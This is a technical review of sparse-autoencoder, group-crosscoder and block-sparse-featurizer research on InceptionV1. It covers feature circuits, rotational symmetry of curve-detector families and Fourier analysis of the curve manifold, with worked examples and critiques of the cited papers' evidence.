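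The circuit begins with two features in mixed4b, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right. Both feed the mixed4c feature that has about 40 per cent of its norm in the 5×5 branch. This feature connects to three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. According to Bozoukov, the neurons that contribute most to these features are in the 5×5 branches. He describes the mixed4c feature in one place as a detector of animal faces and in another as one of animals near the bottom of the image.

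A feature that responds to animals facing either way would be a sensible step from pose to identity, comparable to the complex Gabor neurons of conv2d1. The ablation method provides little support for this interpretation because it removes an entire activation vector, which may contain 32 active features. If a photograph shows a fluffy white dog facing left, ablating the vector removes the features for fur along with those for pose, and the change in the next layer could come entirely from the fur.

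Another weakness of the matching step is that it always returns a feature, however poor the match. Among 8,192 random directions in a layer of 512 neurons, the closest to any given vector would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.17. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, which can raise the similarity further. Bozoukov does not report the similarities for the links in his circuit or the sizes of the ablation effects, so readers cannot judge how much better than chance the matches are.

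A more precise experiment would adapt the method from Anthropic's notes, subtracting only the selected feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, and using other features active at the same position as controls. The link would be credible if, across many photographs, removing the left-facing and right-facing features weakened the mixed4c feature far more than removing the controls did. No one has rebuilt a feature-level circuit in InceptionV1 by hand, as *Curve Circuits* did for the curve neurons.

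Bozoukov's other evidence for a connection between layers comes from UMAP, a method that places high-dimensional points on a flat plot while trying to keep close neighbours together. He plotted the 5×5 decoder vectors of mixed4b and mixed4c separately. In both plots, animal features formed a ring around the others, though the plot for mixed4c also had a cluster near the top. He took the rings as a sign of similar structure and suggested that the network might copy some features from one layer to the next.

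Similar outlines in two UMAP plots are not enough to show copying, because UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than overall shapes, and its plots can change with its settings and random starting point. Even if the rings proved stable, they wouldn't identify which feature in mixed4b corresponds to which in mixed4c. If features are copied, matching features should fire on the same photographs at the same positions, and ablating the earlier feature should weaken its counterpart more than it weakens other features in mixed4c.

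### Mixed5b

Mixed5b, the last mixed layer, has 1,024 neurons at each position of a 7 by 7 grid. Gorton explored it in a 2024 blog post, "Interpretable features and circuits in InceptionV1's mixed5b". She had announced the work in the LessWrong discussion of Apollo Research's project ideas, writing that she had trained SAEs on all layers of InceptionV1 and that the features looked very good throughout. She reported interpretable, monosemantic features in the final layer, which to her knowledge no one had found before, and planned to analyze circuits between the last few layers.

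Bozoukov credits the post with finding interpretable features among mixed5b's polysemantic neurons and a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b, but does not describe what the circuit computes. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, calls mixed5b's representations higher-level and therefore cleaner, and finds the families of SAE features in mixed3b much fuzzier. These descriptions suggest that SAEs work on late layers as well as early ones, but they don't give the share of mixed5b features that are interpretable or the strength of the links in the circuit.

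Features in mixed5b are easier to test than those in earlier layers because no ReLU follows it. The network averages the layer's activations over the 49 positions and applies a linear classifier. A feature's contribution to a category's score is therefore its average activation multiplied by the dot product of its direction with the category's weights. Suppose a feature for floppy ears has an activation of 7 at seven positions and zero elsewhere, for an average of 1. If the dot product with the weights for "beagle" is 2, the feature adds 2 to the beagle score, which multiplies the odds of "beagle" against an unaffected category by e², or about 7.4. A researcher could calculate this for every feature and category from the weights and recorded activations, without running any ablations.

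## Group crosscoders and the symmetry of feature families

InceptionV1 has families of neurons that detect the same feature at different rotations, such as the ten curve neurons of mixed3b. Olah and colleagues called these families equivariant because rotating the image has roughly the same effect as swapping the neurons. They had to find the families by hand. In October 2024, Gorton introduced the group crosscoder, an SAE variant designed to find such families automatically and identify the symmetries of each feature.

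### Families sorted by hand

A curve looks the same again only after rotating 360 degrees, a line after 180, and a hatch texture after 90. The family of hatch texture detectors therefore covers a quarter turn and then repeats.

Families can also vary in colour. If a neuron detects red on the left and green on the right, rotating the image by half a turn and moving both colours halfway round the colour wheel each swap the two sides, so rotation and hue are not independent in this family. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become common.

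A family may lack some rotated copies, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that it may also include a member that is wired slightly differently from the rest. Their best evidence that the families were more than a convenient way of sorting neurons came from a network that they forced to learn 16 rotated copies of half its neurons. Its version of mixed3b learned families of detectors for curves, object boundaries, oriented fur and divots (sharp curves that stick out). The constraint guaranteed rotated copies but did not determine which patterns they would detect.

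### Training on 32 versions of each image

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder six days before Gorton's paper. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from a single set of features, so one feature can have a different direction in each layer. Gorton used activations from transformed copies of the input image instead of activations from several layers.

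She used 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and the mirror image of each. Together these 32 transformations form what mathematicians call a dihedral group. She built each training example as follows:

1. Run all 32 versions of an ImageNet photograph through the network and record the activations of mixed3b.
2. In the grid for the untransformed photograph, sample ten positions as for her earlier SAEs. A circular mask excludes positions near the edge, which rotation would disturb.
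3. Undo each transformation on its own activation grid, so that the same coordinates refer to the same part of the photograph in all 32 grids.
4. For each sampled position, join the 32 activation vectors end to end.

With all 480 neurons of mixed3b, the joined vector has 32 blocks and 15,360 entries. The blocks do not line up perfectly, because only eight of the 32 transformations map a square grid exactly onto itself. For the others, the matching point usually falls between grid positions. Gorton does not specify how she handled this, but if she used the nearest position, it could be up to 0.7 of a cell away, or about 6 pixels in the image. That is small compared with a curve's radius of 60 pixels, but the curve neurons can be sensitive to small changes in their input.

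The encoder reads only x₀, the block for the untransformed image. The decoder has to predict x, the vector with all 32 blocks:

f(x₀) = ReLU(Wₑx₀ + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x₀) + b_d

Training minimises the average over all examples of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x₀) ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, now with 15,360 entries. The first block of dᵢ gives the neurons that respond to the feature's pattern as it appears in the photograph. Each of the other blocks gives the neurons that respond after one particular rotation or reflection. Because the encoder needs only one image, feature visualisation works as it does for an ordinary SAE. An encoder that read all the blocks would need 32 images at every step of the optimisation.

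Predicting the rotated images also encourages the crosscoder to separate patterns that an ordinary SAE might merge. The neuron mixed3b/n/359, for example, responds to both left and right curves. A quarter turn anticlockwise makes a left-bulging curve bulge down and a right-bulging curve bulge up, so a feature that fired equally for both could predict only what the two rotated images have in common. Gorton does not report whether her crosscoder learned a double-curve feature. If it did not, that would support her suspicion that the double-curve feature in her first SAE was an error.

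Gorton's penalty depends on the length of the whole direction, whereas Lindsey and colleagues added up the lengths of the separate blocks in their experiments. For a feature with 32 blocks of length 1, the sum is 32, while the length of the whole direction is √32, or about 5.7. Gorton's version therefore penalizes a feature much less for extending over all the transformations. This suits a search for symmetrical families but is less suited to finding features that exist at only a few orientations. Lindsey and colleagues likewise recommended the sum for finding features specific to one layer.

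### Rotation as a shift of blocks

A smaller example with four rotations shows how the crosscoder relates two members of a family. Suppose a layer has six neurons. U, L, D and R detect curves that bulge up, left, down and right, while H and V detect horizontal and vertical lines. An upward curve excites U with strength 1 and, because its middle is nearly horizontal, H with strength ½. The table shows the blocks of four features, with rotations anticlockwise.

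| Feature | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upward curve | U + ½H | L + ½V | D + ½H | R + ½V |
| leftward curve | L + ½V | D + ½H | R + ½V | U + ½H |
| horizontal line | H | V | H | V |
| vertical line | V | H | V | H |

If every block in the upward curve's row moves one place to the left, and the first block moves to the end, the result is exactly the row for the leftward curve. Rotating a feature therefore shifts its blocks without changing the numbers inside them.

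Without a shift, the upward and leftward curves share no active neurons in any block, so their cosine similarity is 0. The upward curve and the horizontal line have a dot product of 4 × ½ = 2 and lengths of √5 and 2, so their cosine similarity is 2/(2√5), or about 0.45. Ordinary cosine similarity would therefore group the upward curve with a line before grouping it with another curve.

Gorton defined the similarity of two features as the largest cosine over all the transformations g in the group:

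Sᵢⱼ = max cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ))

In the example, the best shift raises the similarity of the two curves from 0 to 1. The similarity of the upward curve and the horizontal line stays at 0.45, because shifting by one block reduces it to 0 and shifting by two returns it to 0.45.

Reflections add a second half to each feature, containing the mirror image of each rotated version. Leaving out the line neurons, the two halves are L D R U and R D L U for the leftward curve, and R U L D and L U R D for the rightward curve. To get from the leftward curve to the rightward one, we swap the halves and then reverse everything after the first block in each half.

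The rule printed in Gorton's paper reverses only the second half after the swap. This would give the rightward curve a first half of R D L U, but a curve that bulges right would bulge up, not down, after a quarter turn anticlockwise. Two reflections should also restore the original feature, and applying the printed rule twice does not. The mistake may be only in the write-up. If it was also in the code, it would hardly affect curves, because a rotation alone turns a left curve into a right one. For shapes such as S-curves, which no rotation can turn into their mirror images, the similarity of mirrored pairs would come out too low.

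### Curves, lines and clusters

Comparing a feature's blocks with one another shows which transformations leave its pattern unchanged. In the example, the horizontal line has the same block at 0 and 180 degrees, so the cosine between the two is 1. For the upward curve, the blocks at those angles are U + ½H and D + ½H, and their cosine is 0.2.

Gorton made this comparison for three features of decreasing curvature. The curve features match themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature, number 295 in the crosscoder's dictionary, also matches itself after a half turn. The shapes have these same symmetries, so the result mainly confirms that the method works. It also indicates that the line feature does not require a particular side of the line to be darker, since a half turn swaps the two sides. Applying the same calculation to every feature in the dictionary could reveal unnoticed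 symmetries, but Gorton presents only these three cases.

To look for families, she calculated the similarity of every pair of features and used UMAP to map the features into four dimensions and then two. The features formed distinct clusters that largely correspond to the families the Circuits researchers had proposed for mixed3b. Some clusters also had an internal order. For example, one that she labelled "divots and corners" runs from angular to curved shapes.

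For comparison, she trained a standard SAE on all of mixed3b and plotted its features the same way, but with ordinary cosine similarity. Some families, such as the curve detectors, had visible internal structure, but the boundaries between families were much less clear. She concluded that group crosscoders separate feature types more clearly and more objectively than standard SAEs.

### What produced the clusters

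The comparison changes both the training method and the measure of similarity. The new measure by design favours grouping rotated copies. In the six-neuron example, it raises the similarity of two curves from 0 to 1 without changing the features. An ordinary SAE would therefore probably show some of the clearer separation if its features were compared in the same way.

An appendix to Gorton's paper describes how to do this. Before the crosscoder work, she had taken features from her existing SAEs for mixed3b and recorded how strongly each fired on every transformed version of many images. Rearranging these activations within each image simulates rotating the feature, and one can then take the largest similarity as before. She abandoned this approach because the vectors become very long and hard to analyse, and she left out its results. Those results would be the natural control, because if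 the SAE features formed equally clear clusters, the improvement would come from the measure, and training on transformed images would have added little.

A group crosscoder learns separate features for the upward and leftward curves, because each fires for different untransformed images. For each feature, it also learns how the network responds when the pattern is rotated. Researchers group the rotated copies after training by comparing the features. Lindsey and colleagues had described crosscoders as building the clustering into training, but that description applies to one feature that persists across several layers.

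A high similarity also doesn't require the network to be equivariant. Suppose neuron D is missing from the example, so that a downward curve excites only H. The upward curve becomes

U + ½H, L + ½V, ½H, R + ½V

and the leftward curve becomes

L + ½V, ½H, R + ½V, U + ½H.

They are still exact shifts of each other, with a similarity of 1, because both directions reflect the same gap in the network. The measure finds features whose patterns are rotated copies, whether or not the network represents every copy equally well.

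The block lengths would reveal the gap. In this example, the block for the downward curve has length 0.5, while the others have length 1.12. Plotting block length against angle for the curve features of mixed3b would show the orientations at which the layer as a whole responds weakly to curves. Gorton does not report these lengths, though the trained crosscoder contains them.

The clusters are a matter of visual judgement. UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and Gorton gives no score for how well the clusters match the older families. Someone could label a random sample of features without seeing the plot, then count how often a feature's nearest neighbour has the same label. The same test could also compare the crosscoder fairly with the ordinary SAE. Even a perfect match would not show that the families are natural divisions, since the early-vision catalogue described many of them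 as categories of convenience.

Her crosscoder also had much less training than her earlier SAEs, with one pass through about 12 million examples compared with about 500 passes. Limited compute may explain the difference, since even one pass requires running the network on about 38 million transformed images.

The L1 coefficient was also lower, at 0.0000003, about a twelfth of the earlier value for mixed3b. Joining 32 equally strong blocks multiplies the squared error by 32 but the penalty by only 5.7, so keeping the same balance would have required a larger coefficient. If Gorton scaled the activations and the loss as before, the sparsity penalty was more than 60 times weaker relative to the error. She does not report how many features are active at a position. Some of her features could therefore be mixtures, although mixtures would tend to blur the clusters.

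Mixed3b suits this method because many of its neurons come in rotated families. Rotated copies matter less in the later layers, where Olah and colleagues found mostly mirror-image pairs, and upside-down dogs are much rarer in ImageNet than upside-down curves. A crosscoder for those layers might need only the original image and its mirror image, which would cut the number of blocks from 32 to two.

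### Building symmetry into the autoencoder

The group crosscoder learns a separate block for each transformation. In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) tried a more compact description. They trained autoencoders on synthetic images and found that a single matrix could explain how the activations change when the images rotate. This fits an older result that Gorton cites, in which Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) found evidence of equivariance in networks by studying linear maps between an image's representations before and after a transformation. Such maps show that activations change in a regular way, but they don't identify the features involved.

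In the six-neuron example, the matrix for a quarter turn would send U to L, L to D, D to R and R back to U, and would exchange H and V. Applying it four times would restore the original activations. Without neuron D, no single matrix works. A downward curve then excites only H, just as a faint horizontal line does, but after a quarter turn the curve should excite R and V, while the line should excite only V. A matrix cannot map the same input to two different outputs. The accuracy of the best matrix therefore tests the network's equivariance, while the similarity between crosscoder features does not.

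Running this test on mixed3b would take fairly little compute. A matrix for its 480 neurons has 230,400 entries, the same number as in the decoder directions of 15 group crosscoder features. Applying the matrix for a 22.5-degree turn 16 times should also restore the original activations. A large error for curves at particular orientations would suggest gaps in the family.

Erdogan and Lucic used their finding to build SAEs that account for rotation and adapt to how equivariant the underlying network is. This flexibility would matter for InceptionV1 because an SAE with exact equivariance built in would treat the curve family as complete and evenly spaced, and could fill its gaps with features the network doesn't have.

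Probes, which are simple classifiers that predict properties of an image from the features alone, performed better when trained on the adaptive SAEs than on regular ones. This is better evidence that symmetry helps than a UMAP plot, because it does not depend on how a person draws the clusters. It is still indirect evidence about mixed3b, because synthetic images can have exact, known symmetries, whereas photographs have a usual way up. A feature can also be useful to a probe even if the network does not use it.

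Both methods require the researcher to choose the transformation before training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues more generally for methods that search a trained dictionary for coherent groups of entries, instead of examining directions one at a time. Gorton suggests extending group crosscoders to changes of scale or hue, which would cover the colour families and the circle detectors that recur at different sizes. This would still not cover some of the families from 2020, such as the detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted dogs, because no simple image transformation changes snout length.

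## One subspace for all curve orientations

Group crosscoders learn a separate feature for each orientation of a curve, and researchers group the features afterwards. Goodfire's block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) search for a small subspace that holds every orientation. *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026), which introduces BSFs, applies them to InceptionV1's curve detectors. Nick Cammarata, the first author of the 2020 curve study, is one of its authors. The researchers concluded that the curve neurons and the SAE's curve features are partial views of a single curve manifold.

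As a drawn curve rotates through a full turn, a layer's activation vector shifts gradually and traces a closed loop. Gorton observed in 2024 that the curve features form a manifold, and Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* cites her work as evidence of curved geometry in neural networks. Any layer that responds smoothly to orientation has such a loop. It remains open whether many separate directions or one subspace describes the loop better.

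### Why single directions cut a circle into slices

When an SAE feature is active, it adds a positive multiple of one fixed direction. If activations lie on a unit circle and the SAE can use only one feature at a time, four evenly spaced features miss 18 per cent of the squared length on average, eight miss 5 per cent, and sixteen miss 1.3 per cent. Each new feature lowers the error, so training keeps dividing the circle into narrower slices.

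Two perpendicular axes would describe every point exactly, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ, though an SAE would need four entries because its activations can't be negative. But the L1 penalty would then be proportional to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which rises from 1 on an axis to 1.41 on a diagonal. The penalty therefore favours an extra feature along the diagonal, just as it favours features that interpolate between two curve neurons.

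A block groups the two coordinates into one unit. If the penalty is their combined length, √(cos² θ + sin² θ), it equals 1 at every orientation, and adding directions doesn't reduce it.

*Structuring Sparsity* also gives a probabilistic argument for blocks. Suppose an activation vector x is the sum of contributions from a few blocks, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Each block is present with probability p, and its b coordinates are then equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius R. The most probable explanation of x is the one that minimises

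½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

where λ = σ² ln(V(1 − p)/p) and V is the volume of the ball.

With σ² = 1, p = 0.01 and R = 5, for example, a two-dimensional block has a description length of about 9.0, while two one-dimensional entries have a length of 6.9 each, or 13.8 together. A dictionary of single directions therefore needs a longer description to represent a two-dimensional feature exactly. It can shorten the description by using one direction that fits only a narrow range of orientations. The researchers regard the many curve features in SAEs as the predictable result of this mismatch between one-dimensional entries and a two-dimensional feature.

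The derivation shows which penalty suits data of this kind, but it doesn't show that InceptionV1 produces such data. The researchers present the model as a hypothesis. The model also isn't specific to circles, since a block can hold any shape that fits inside its subspace.

### The Grassmannian featurizer

The researchers built three kinds of BSF and used the Grassmannian BSF for the curves. (A Grassmannian is a mathematical space in which each point is a subspace.) Each block consists of b directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. For InceptionV1, b was 16. The featurizer processes an activation vector x in three steps:

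1. For each block g, it computes b coordinates, z_g = γxD_gᵀ. The rows of D_g are the block's directions, and γ is a positive number shared by all blocks.
2. It keeps a fixed number of blocks, those whose coordinates have the greatest combined length, and sets the others to zero.
3. It adds up the contributions z_gD_g of the remaining blocks to reconstruct x.

The encoder and decoder share the same directions, and training adjusts γ to compensate for the signal this loses. Training minimises the reconstruction error, with an auxiliary term that trains the runner-up blocks to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed. The directions drift slightly from perpendicular during training, so the program corrects them every 20 steps.

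Suppose two blocks each cover two of four neurons, with γ = 1, and only one block can be active. For x = (3, 4, 1, 2), the blocks have lengths 5 and about 2.2. The featurizer keeps the first and returns (3, 4, 0, 0). If that block used the directions (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) instead, its coordinates would be 0 and 5, but its length and the reconstruction would be the same. The individual coordinates therefore have no meaning of their own, and researchers have to interpret the subspace as a whole.

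Coordinates can also be negative. If the first two neurons have activations of 0 and 5, the coordinates along the rotated directions are −3 and 4, which reconstruct (0, 5) exactly. A ReLU would change the −3 to zero, and the reconstruction would be (2.4, 3.2), so BSFs don't use one.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun tested all three BSFs on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres, along with some single directions. On average, the BSFs recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each component's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE and 99 per cent for an ideal method. The SAE did worse even when they matched its best set of directions against a single block of the same size. The data followed the same model used to derive the BSFs, so these results show that BSFs work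 when their assumptions hold.

### The block that responds to every curve

The researchers drew curves at 1,800 orientations, 0.2 degrees apart, and found one block that was active for all of them. In their radial plots, each neuron and each SAE feature produces a narrow lobe, while the block produces one connected region covering the full circle.

Checking that a block responds to curves at every orientation is a weak test when the block has 16 dimensions. The ten curve neurons span only ten dimensions, so the block could contain all of them. It would then respond at every orientation because at least one of those neurons responds at each orientation.

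A researcher could check for this by calculating the share of each neuron's axis, by squared length, that lies inside the block. Across all the neurons in the layer, these shares add up to 16. If the ten curve neurons each had a share close to 1, the block would mostly duplicate them. If much of the total came from double curve detectors and other polysemantic neurons, the block would contain signals that the 2020 study missed, as Gorton's gap-filling features suggest.

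The drawings also contain little besides the curve, so few other blocks compete to be among the limited number of active blocks. The paper's account of the experiment doesn't report how often the block fires for curves in photographs or what else makes it fire, both of which the 2020 study examined in detail for one neuron. The account also omits the number of blocks, how many can be active at once and the exact layer, though the comparison with the ten neurons suggests the layer is mixed3b.

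### Fourier modes

To see how the block encodes orientation, the researchers split its response into Fourier modes. Any response that repeats after a full turn is the sum of a constant and a series of waves. Mode 1 repeats every 360 degrees, mode 2 every 180 and mode 3 every 120. Each leading mode occupies a plane in the block. As the curve turns once, the mode 1 part of the response circles the centre of its plane once, the mode 2 part twice and the mode 3 part three times.

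A mode's share of the variance measures how much it contributes to the changes in response as the curve turns. The total excludes the constant. The table gives the shares in per cent, including those for two artificial inputs that the researchers used as controls.

| Response | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response, before the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's reconstruction | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
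| Control: mode 1 only, after the block | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control: mode 1 plus noise, after the block | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The first three modes account for 89 per cent of the block's variance and span only six of its 16 dimensions. Mode 4 still accounts for more than half as much variance as mode 3, although the researchers treat the higher modes as minor.

At least a quarter of the raw response's variation with curve orientation lies outside the block. Because the block's directions are perpendicular and of length 1, it can't hold more of mode 1 than the raw response does. Mode 1 makes up 43.6 per cent of the raw variance and 58.9 per cent of the block's, so even if the block keeps all of mode 1, it holds at most 43.6/58.9, or 74 per cent, of the raw variance. The scaling by γ doesn't affect this calculation. The fraction of modes 2 and 3 that the block keeps is only about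 half the fraction it keeps of mode 1.

Some of the missing variance may come from neurons that respond to other properties of the drawings, such as straight edges. Some may also lie in other blocks that respond to curves. In that case, the featurizer has split the curve representation into a few large pieces, whereas an SAE splits it into many small ones.

### What the noise test excludes

Fourier modes can describe any response, including pure noise, so power in modes 2 and 3 proves little without a baseline. As a control, the researchers kept mode 1 of the raw response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block. Modes 2 and 3 were 470 and 314 times as strong in the real response as in the control.

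The researchers also passed mode 1 through the block without noise, and only mode 1 came out. The design implies this result, because the block's output is a linear function of its input as long as the block stays active, and a linear function can't turn one mode into another.

The appendix gives the noise floor as 0.06 per cent per mode in the text but 0.04 per cent in its table. The table's figure is consistent with the other results. Noise makes up 34.4 per cent of the control's variance after the block. Divided evenly among the roughly 900 modes that 1,800 orientations allow, that should be about 0.04 per cent per mode.

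The test rules out random noise and the featurizer as sources of the higher modes. But the noise it uses for comparison varies independently between orientations 0.2 degrees apart, which spreads the variance evenly over all 900 modes, while a smooth response concentrates its variance in the first few. The large ratios therefore mainly show that the network responds smoothly to orientation, which the 2020 tuning curves had already shown.

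### How narrow tuning produces higher modes

Neurons that respond to a narrow range of orientations must have higher modes, which add to mode 1 near the preferred orientation and offset it elsewhere. A response with only a constant and mode 1, such as (1 + cos θ)/2, is still at 85 per cent of its peak when the curve is 45 degrees off, but the neuron mixed3b/n/379 has almost stopped firing at that angle.

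The following calculation, which is not in the Goodfire paper, estimates how strong these modes should be. In a ring of neurons whose Gaussian tuning curves differ only in preferred orientation, the variance in mode k is proportional to exp(−k²σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of each curve in radians. For σ = 0.5, the first three modes have values of 0.779, 0.368 and 0.105. The total for all modes is 1.272, so these three account for about 61, 29 and 8 per cent of the variance.

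These percentages don't depend on the number of neurons or their spacing, because changing a neuron's preferred orientation shifts the waves in its response without changing their size. A ring with gaps therefore has the same percentages as a complete one, and so does a single neuron.

*Curve Detectors* describes the neurons' tuning as Gaussian-like. At a width of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the response to a curve 45 degrees from the preferred orientation would be 29 per cent of the peak, which is too high for mixed3b/n/379. At 0.35 radians (20 degrees), it would be 8 per cent. The narrower width also matches the raw response much better, as the table of percentages shows.

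| Response | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 | All higher modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, width 0.5 radians | 61.2 | 28.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Ring, width 0.35 radians | 43.5 | 30.1 | 16.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| InceptionV1, raw response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 | 6.3 |

The width of 0.35 was chosen to match mode 1. With no further adjustment, the ring also comes within about half a percentage point of the measured shares for modes 3 and 4. Mode 2 is about four points weaker in InceptionV1 than in the ring, so the network has no surplus of mode 2 to explain separately. Small irregularities may account for the extra variance in the highest modes, since tiny changes in orientation could shift the responses sharply in the 2020 study.

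The ring fits the block's percentages less well, because no single width gives both 59 per cent in mode 1 and 7 per cent in mode 4. But the block holds only part of the response, so its percentages also depend on which part that is.

The modes are still real properties of the activations, and a later layer could extract any of them with suitable weights. But narrowly tuned neurons and Fourier modes can be two descriptions of the same activations, and the percentages can't show which description the network uses. Fel and colleagues call the modes learned symmetries. Better evidence for this would be neurons in mixed4a whose incoming weights make them respond to mode 2 but not mode 1.

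### Neurons that repeat every 180 degrees

Goodfire's researchers credit Olah and colleagues with finding that some families of curve-detecting neurons repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. They explain this by concluding that these neurons read mode 2. Fel and colleagues cite the 2020 catalogue of early vision as the source of the finding.

Other articles from 2020 only partly support this. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues gave lines, not curves, as the pattern that repeats after half a turn. The curve neurons in conv2d2 and mixed3a have echoes, which are weak responses to opposite curves, but the ten curve neurons in mixed3b have none.

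An echo that is an exact copy of the main lobe at a fraction e of its height multiplies the size of every even mode by 1 + e and every odd mode by 1 − e. The odd modes disappear only when e = 1, where the neuron responds equally to opposite curves. In a neuron without an echo, the odd modes must cancel the even ones on the opposite side, so the ten clean neurons can't be responding to mode 2 alone.

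The neurons with echoes also come before mixed3b, so they can't take input from a block in that layer. Neurons within mixed3b receive their input from mixed3a, and their activations are the manifold's coordinates, so even for them the word "read" is misleading.

The double-curve neuron mixed3b/n/359 is a better candidate because it responds to both left and right curves. If the two curves are exactly half a turn apart and excite it equally, its response contains only even modes. If its tuning were also 0.35 radians wide, mode 2 would account for 80 per cent of the variance. Measuring the neuron's tuning curve would show how close it comes to that figure.

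### The SAE used for comparison

The paper's radial plots compare the block with features from a TopK SAE, which the caption attributes to Gorton. But Gorton trained her SAEs with an L1 penalty. The researchers may have trained their own TopK SAE based on her work, or they may have mislabelled hers. If they trained a new one, the plots independently confirm that SAE features fill gaps between the curve neurons. Otherwise, the plots add no new evidence on that point.

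The plots also compare methods with very different capacities. An active block can describe a curve with 16 numbers, while a single SAE feature supplies only one. A fairer comparison would use a group of SAE features with the same total number of coordinates, as in the paper's experiments on artificial data, and measure how accurately each method reconstructs the activations for curves at every orientation.

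### How sparse autoencoders tile a manifold

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which shares many authors with *Structuring Sparsity*, describes three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** A small, fixed group of features is active everywhere on the manifold, and their activations act as coordinates.
- **Shattering:** Each region has its own features, with almost no overlap between regions.
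- **Dilution:** The features of different regions overlap, but no small group covers the whole manifold.

In both shattering and dilution, features tile the manifold, as the curve features do. To find out when each pattern occurs, the researchers mixed 48 known shapes in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK SAEs with 512 entries on the result. Capture worked best when about four features could be active at once. The SAEs shattered the shapes when fewer features could be active and diluted them when more could.

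The researchers then studied a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five types of SAE, none of which achieved compact capture. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupies, which indicates dilution. In the case of calendar years, some features responded to the final digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others indicated the decade. A feature can therefore cover several separate parts of a manifold.

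They also proved that low reconstruction error guarantees capture for an idealised decoder, but only if the dictionary contains a suitable set of directions and all its directions are nearly perpendicular. For a manifold that lies in a plane, the proof requires every pair of directions to have a cosine of at most 1/3. Two slices of a circle 36 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.81, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a dictionary that has sliced the circle this finely.

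When the researchers compared SAEs with one another, individual directions matched poorly, but activations for inputs from a particular manifold matched much better. If the same is true of InceptionV1, retraining Gorton's SAE from different starting weights should change where the curve features peak but leave their combined coverage much the same. If the peaks stayed in the same places, they would more likely reflect something in the network. This test would take little compute because Gorton's SAEs are small.

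The paper also describes a way to group the slices after training. It uses the Ising model from physics to assign a number to each pair of features. The number is positive if the features tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each one fires. This method grouped features from the same manifold better than comparing their decoder directions did, although the comparison used only nine features from three manifolds.

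The method might find the curve features in mixed3b without using drawn curves. Negative values between most pairs would point to shattering, and a mix of positive and negative values would point to dilution.

### Are the slices an artefact?

Goodfire's researchers conclude that the large number of curve features comes from the SAE rather than from InceptionV1. Good evidence supports this for the number of features and the boundaries between them. Michaud and colleagues had shown that larger SAEs can cut the same circle into narrower arcs, and the Llama results show that different SAEs divide the same manifold differently.

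*Structuring Sparsity* adds evidence that blocks describe activations more compactly, by estimating how many bits each method needs to transmit an activation vector to a given accuracy. Much of the saving comes from using fewer bits to identify the active entries. For example, specifying which 5 of 1,000 four-dimensional blocks are active takes 43 bits, while specifying which 20 of 4,000 single directions are active takes 178, though both give 20 active coordinates.

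However, these measurements come from DINOv3, a more recent vision model. For the Grassmannian BSF, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, but the curve block in InceptionV1 has 16. The researchers haven't shown that a block this large gives the shortest description of curves.

The argument against the slices also applies to the block, because each method returns the kind of unit it was built to find. If the researchers had limited blocks to four dimensions, one block could have held modes 1 and 2, but the other modes would have needed other blocks. So the number of blocks needed for curves depends on a setting, just as the number of SAE features does.

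InceptionV1's own neurons also divide orientation into slices, with each of the ten curve neurons responding to its own range. Rotating the axes inside a block makes no difference to a BSF, but it would change what the network computes, because the network applies a ReLU to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have values of 5 and −5 before the ReLU. The ReLU changes the vector to (5, 0). If the network instead applied the ReLU along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the coordinates would be 0 and about 7.1, and the vector would stay the same.

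The hand-written network in *Curve Circuits* further supports treating orientation-tuned neurons as real units, because it is also built from separate neurons of this kind. Those neurons together trace a continuous manifold too, so this doesn't rule one out, but it shows that a set of separate detectors is a workable account of how the network computes the manifold.

Slices are also useful when two curves appear at the same position. BSFs rely on the assumption that each manifold contributes a single point to an activation vector, but two curves contribute two points. In a block that contained only mode 1, two equal curves would be indistinguishable from a single curve midway between them, as they can be with a pair of broadly tuned neurons, and two opposite curves would cancel out. Higher modes can separate such cases, but the researcher must still work out which pair of points produced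 the sum. An SAE with suitable slices could show both curves directly.

The evidence therefore suggests that the number and boundaries of SAE curve features are products of training, but it doesn't show that orientation-tuned units in general are artefacts. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* similarly describes SAE features as useful as long as researchers remember their limits.

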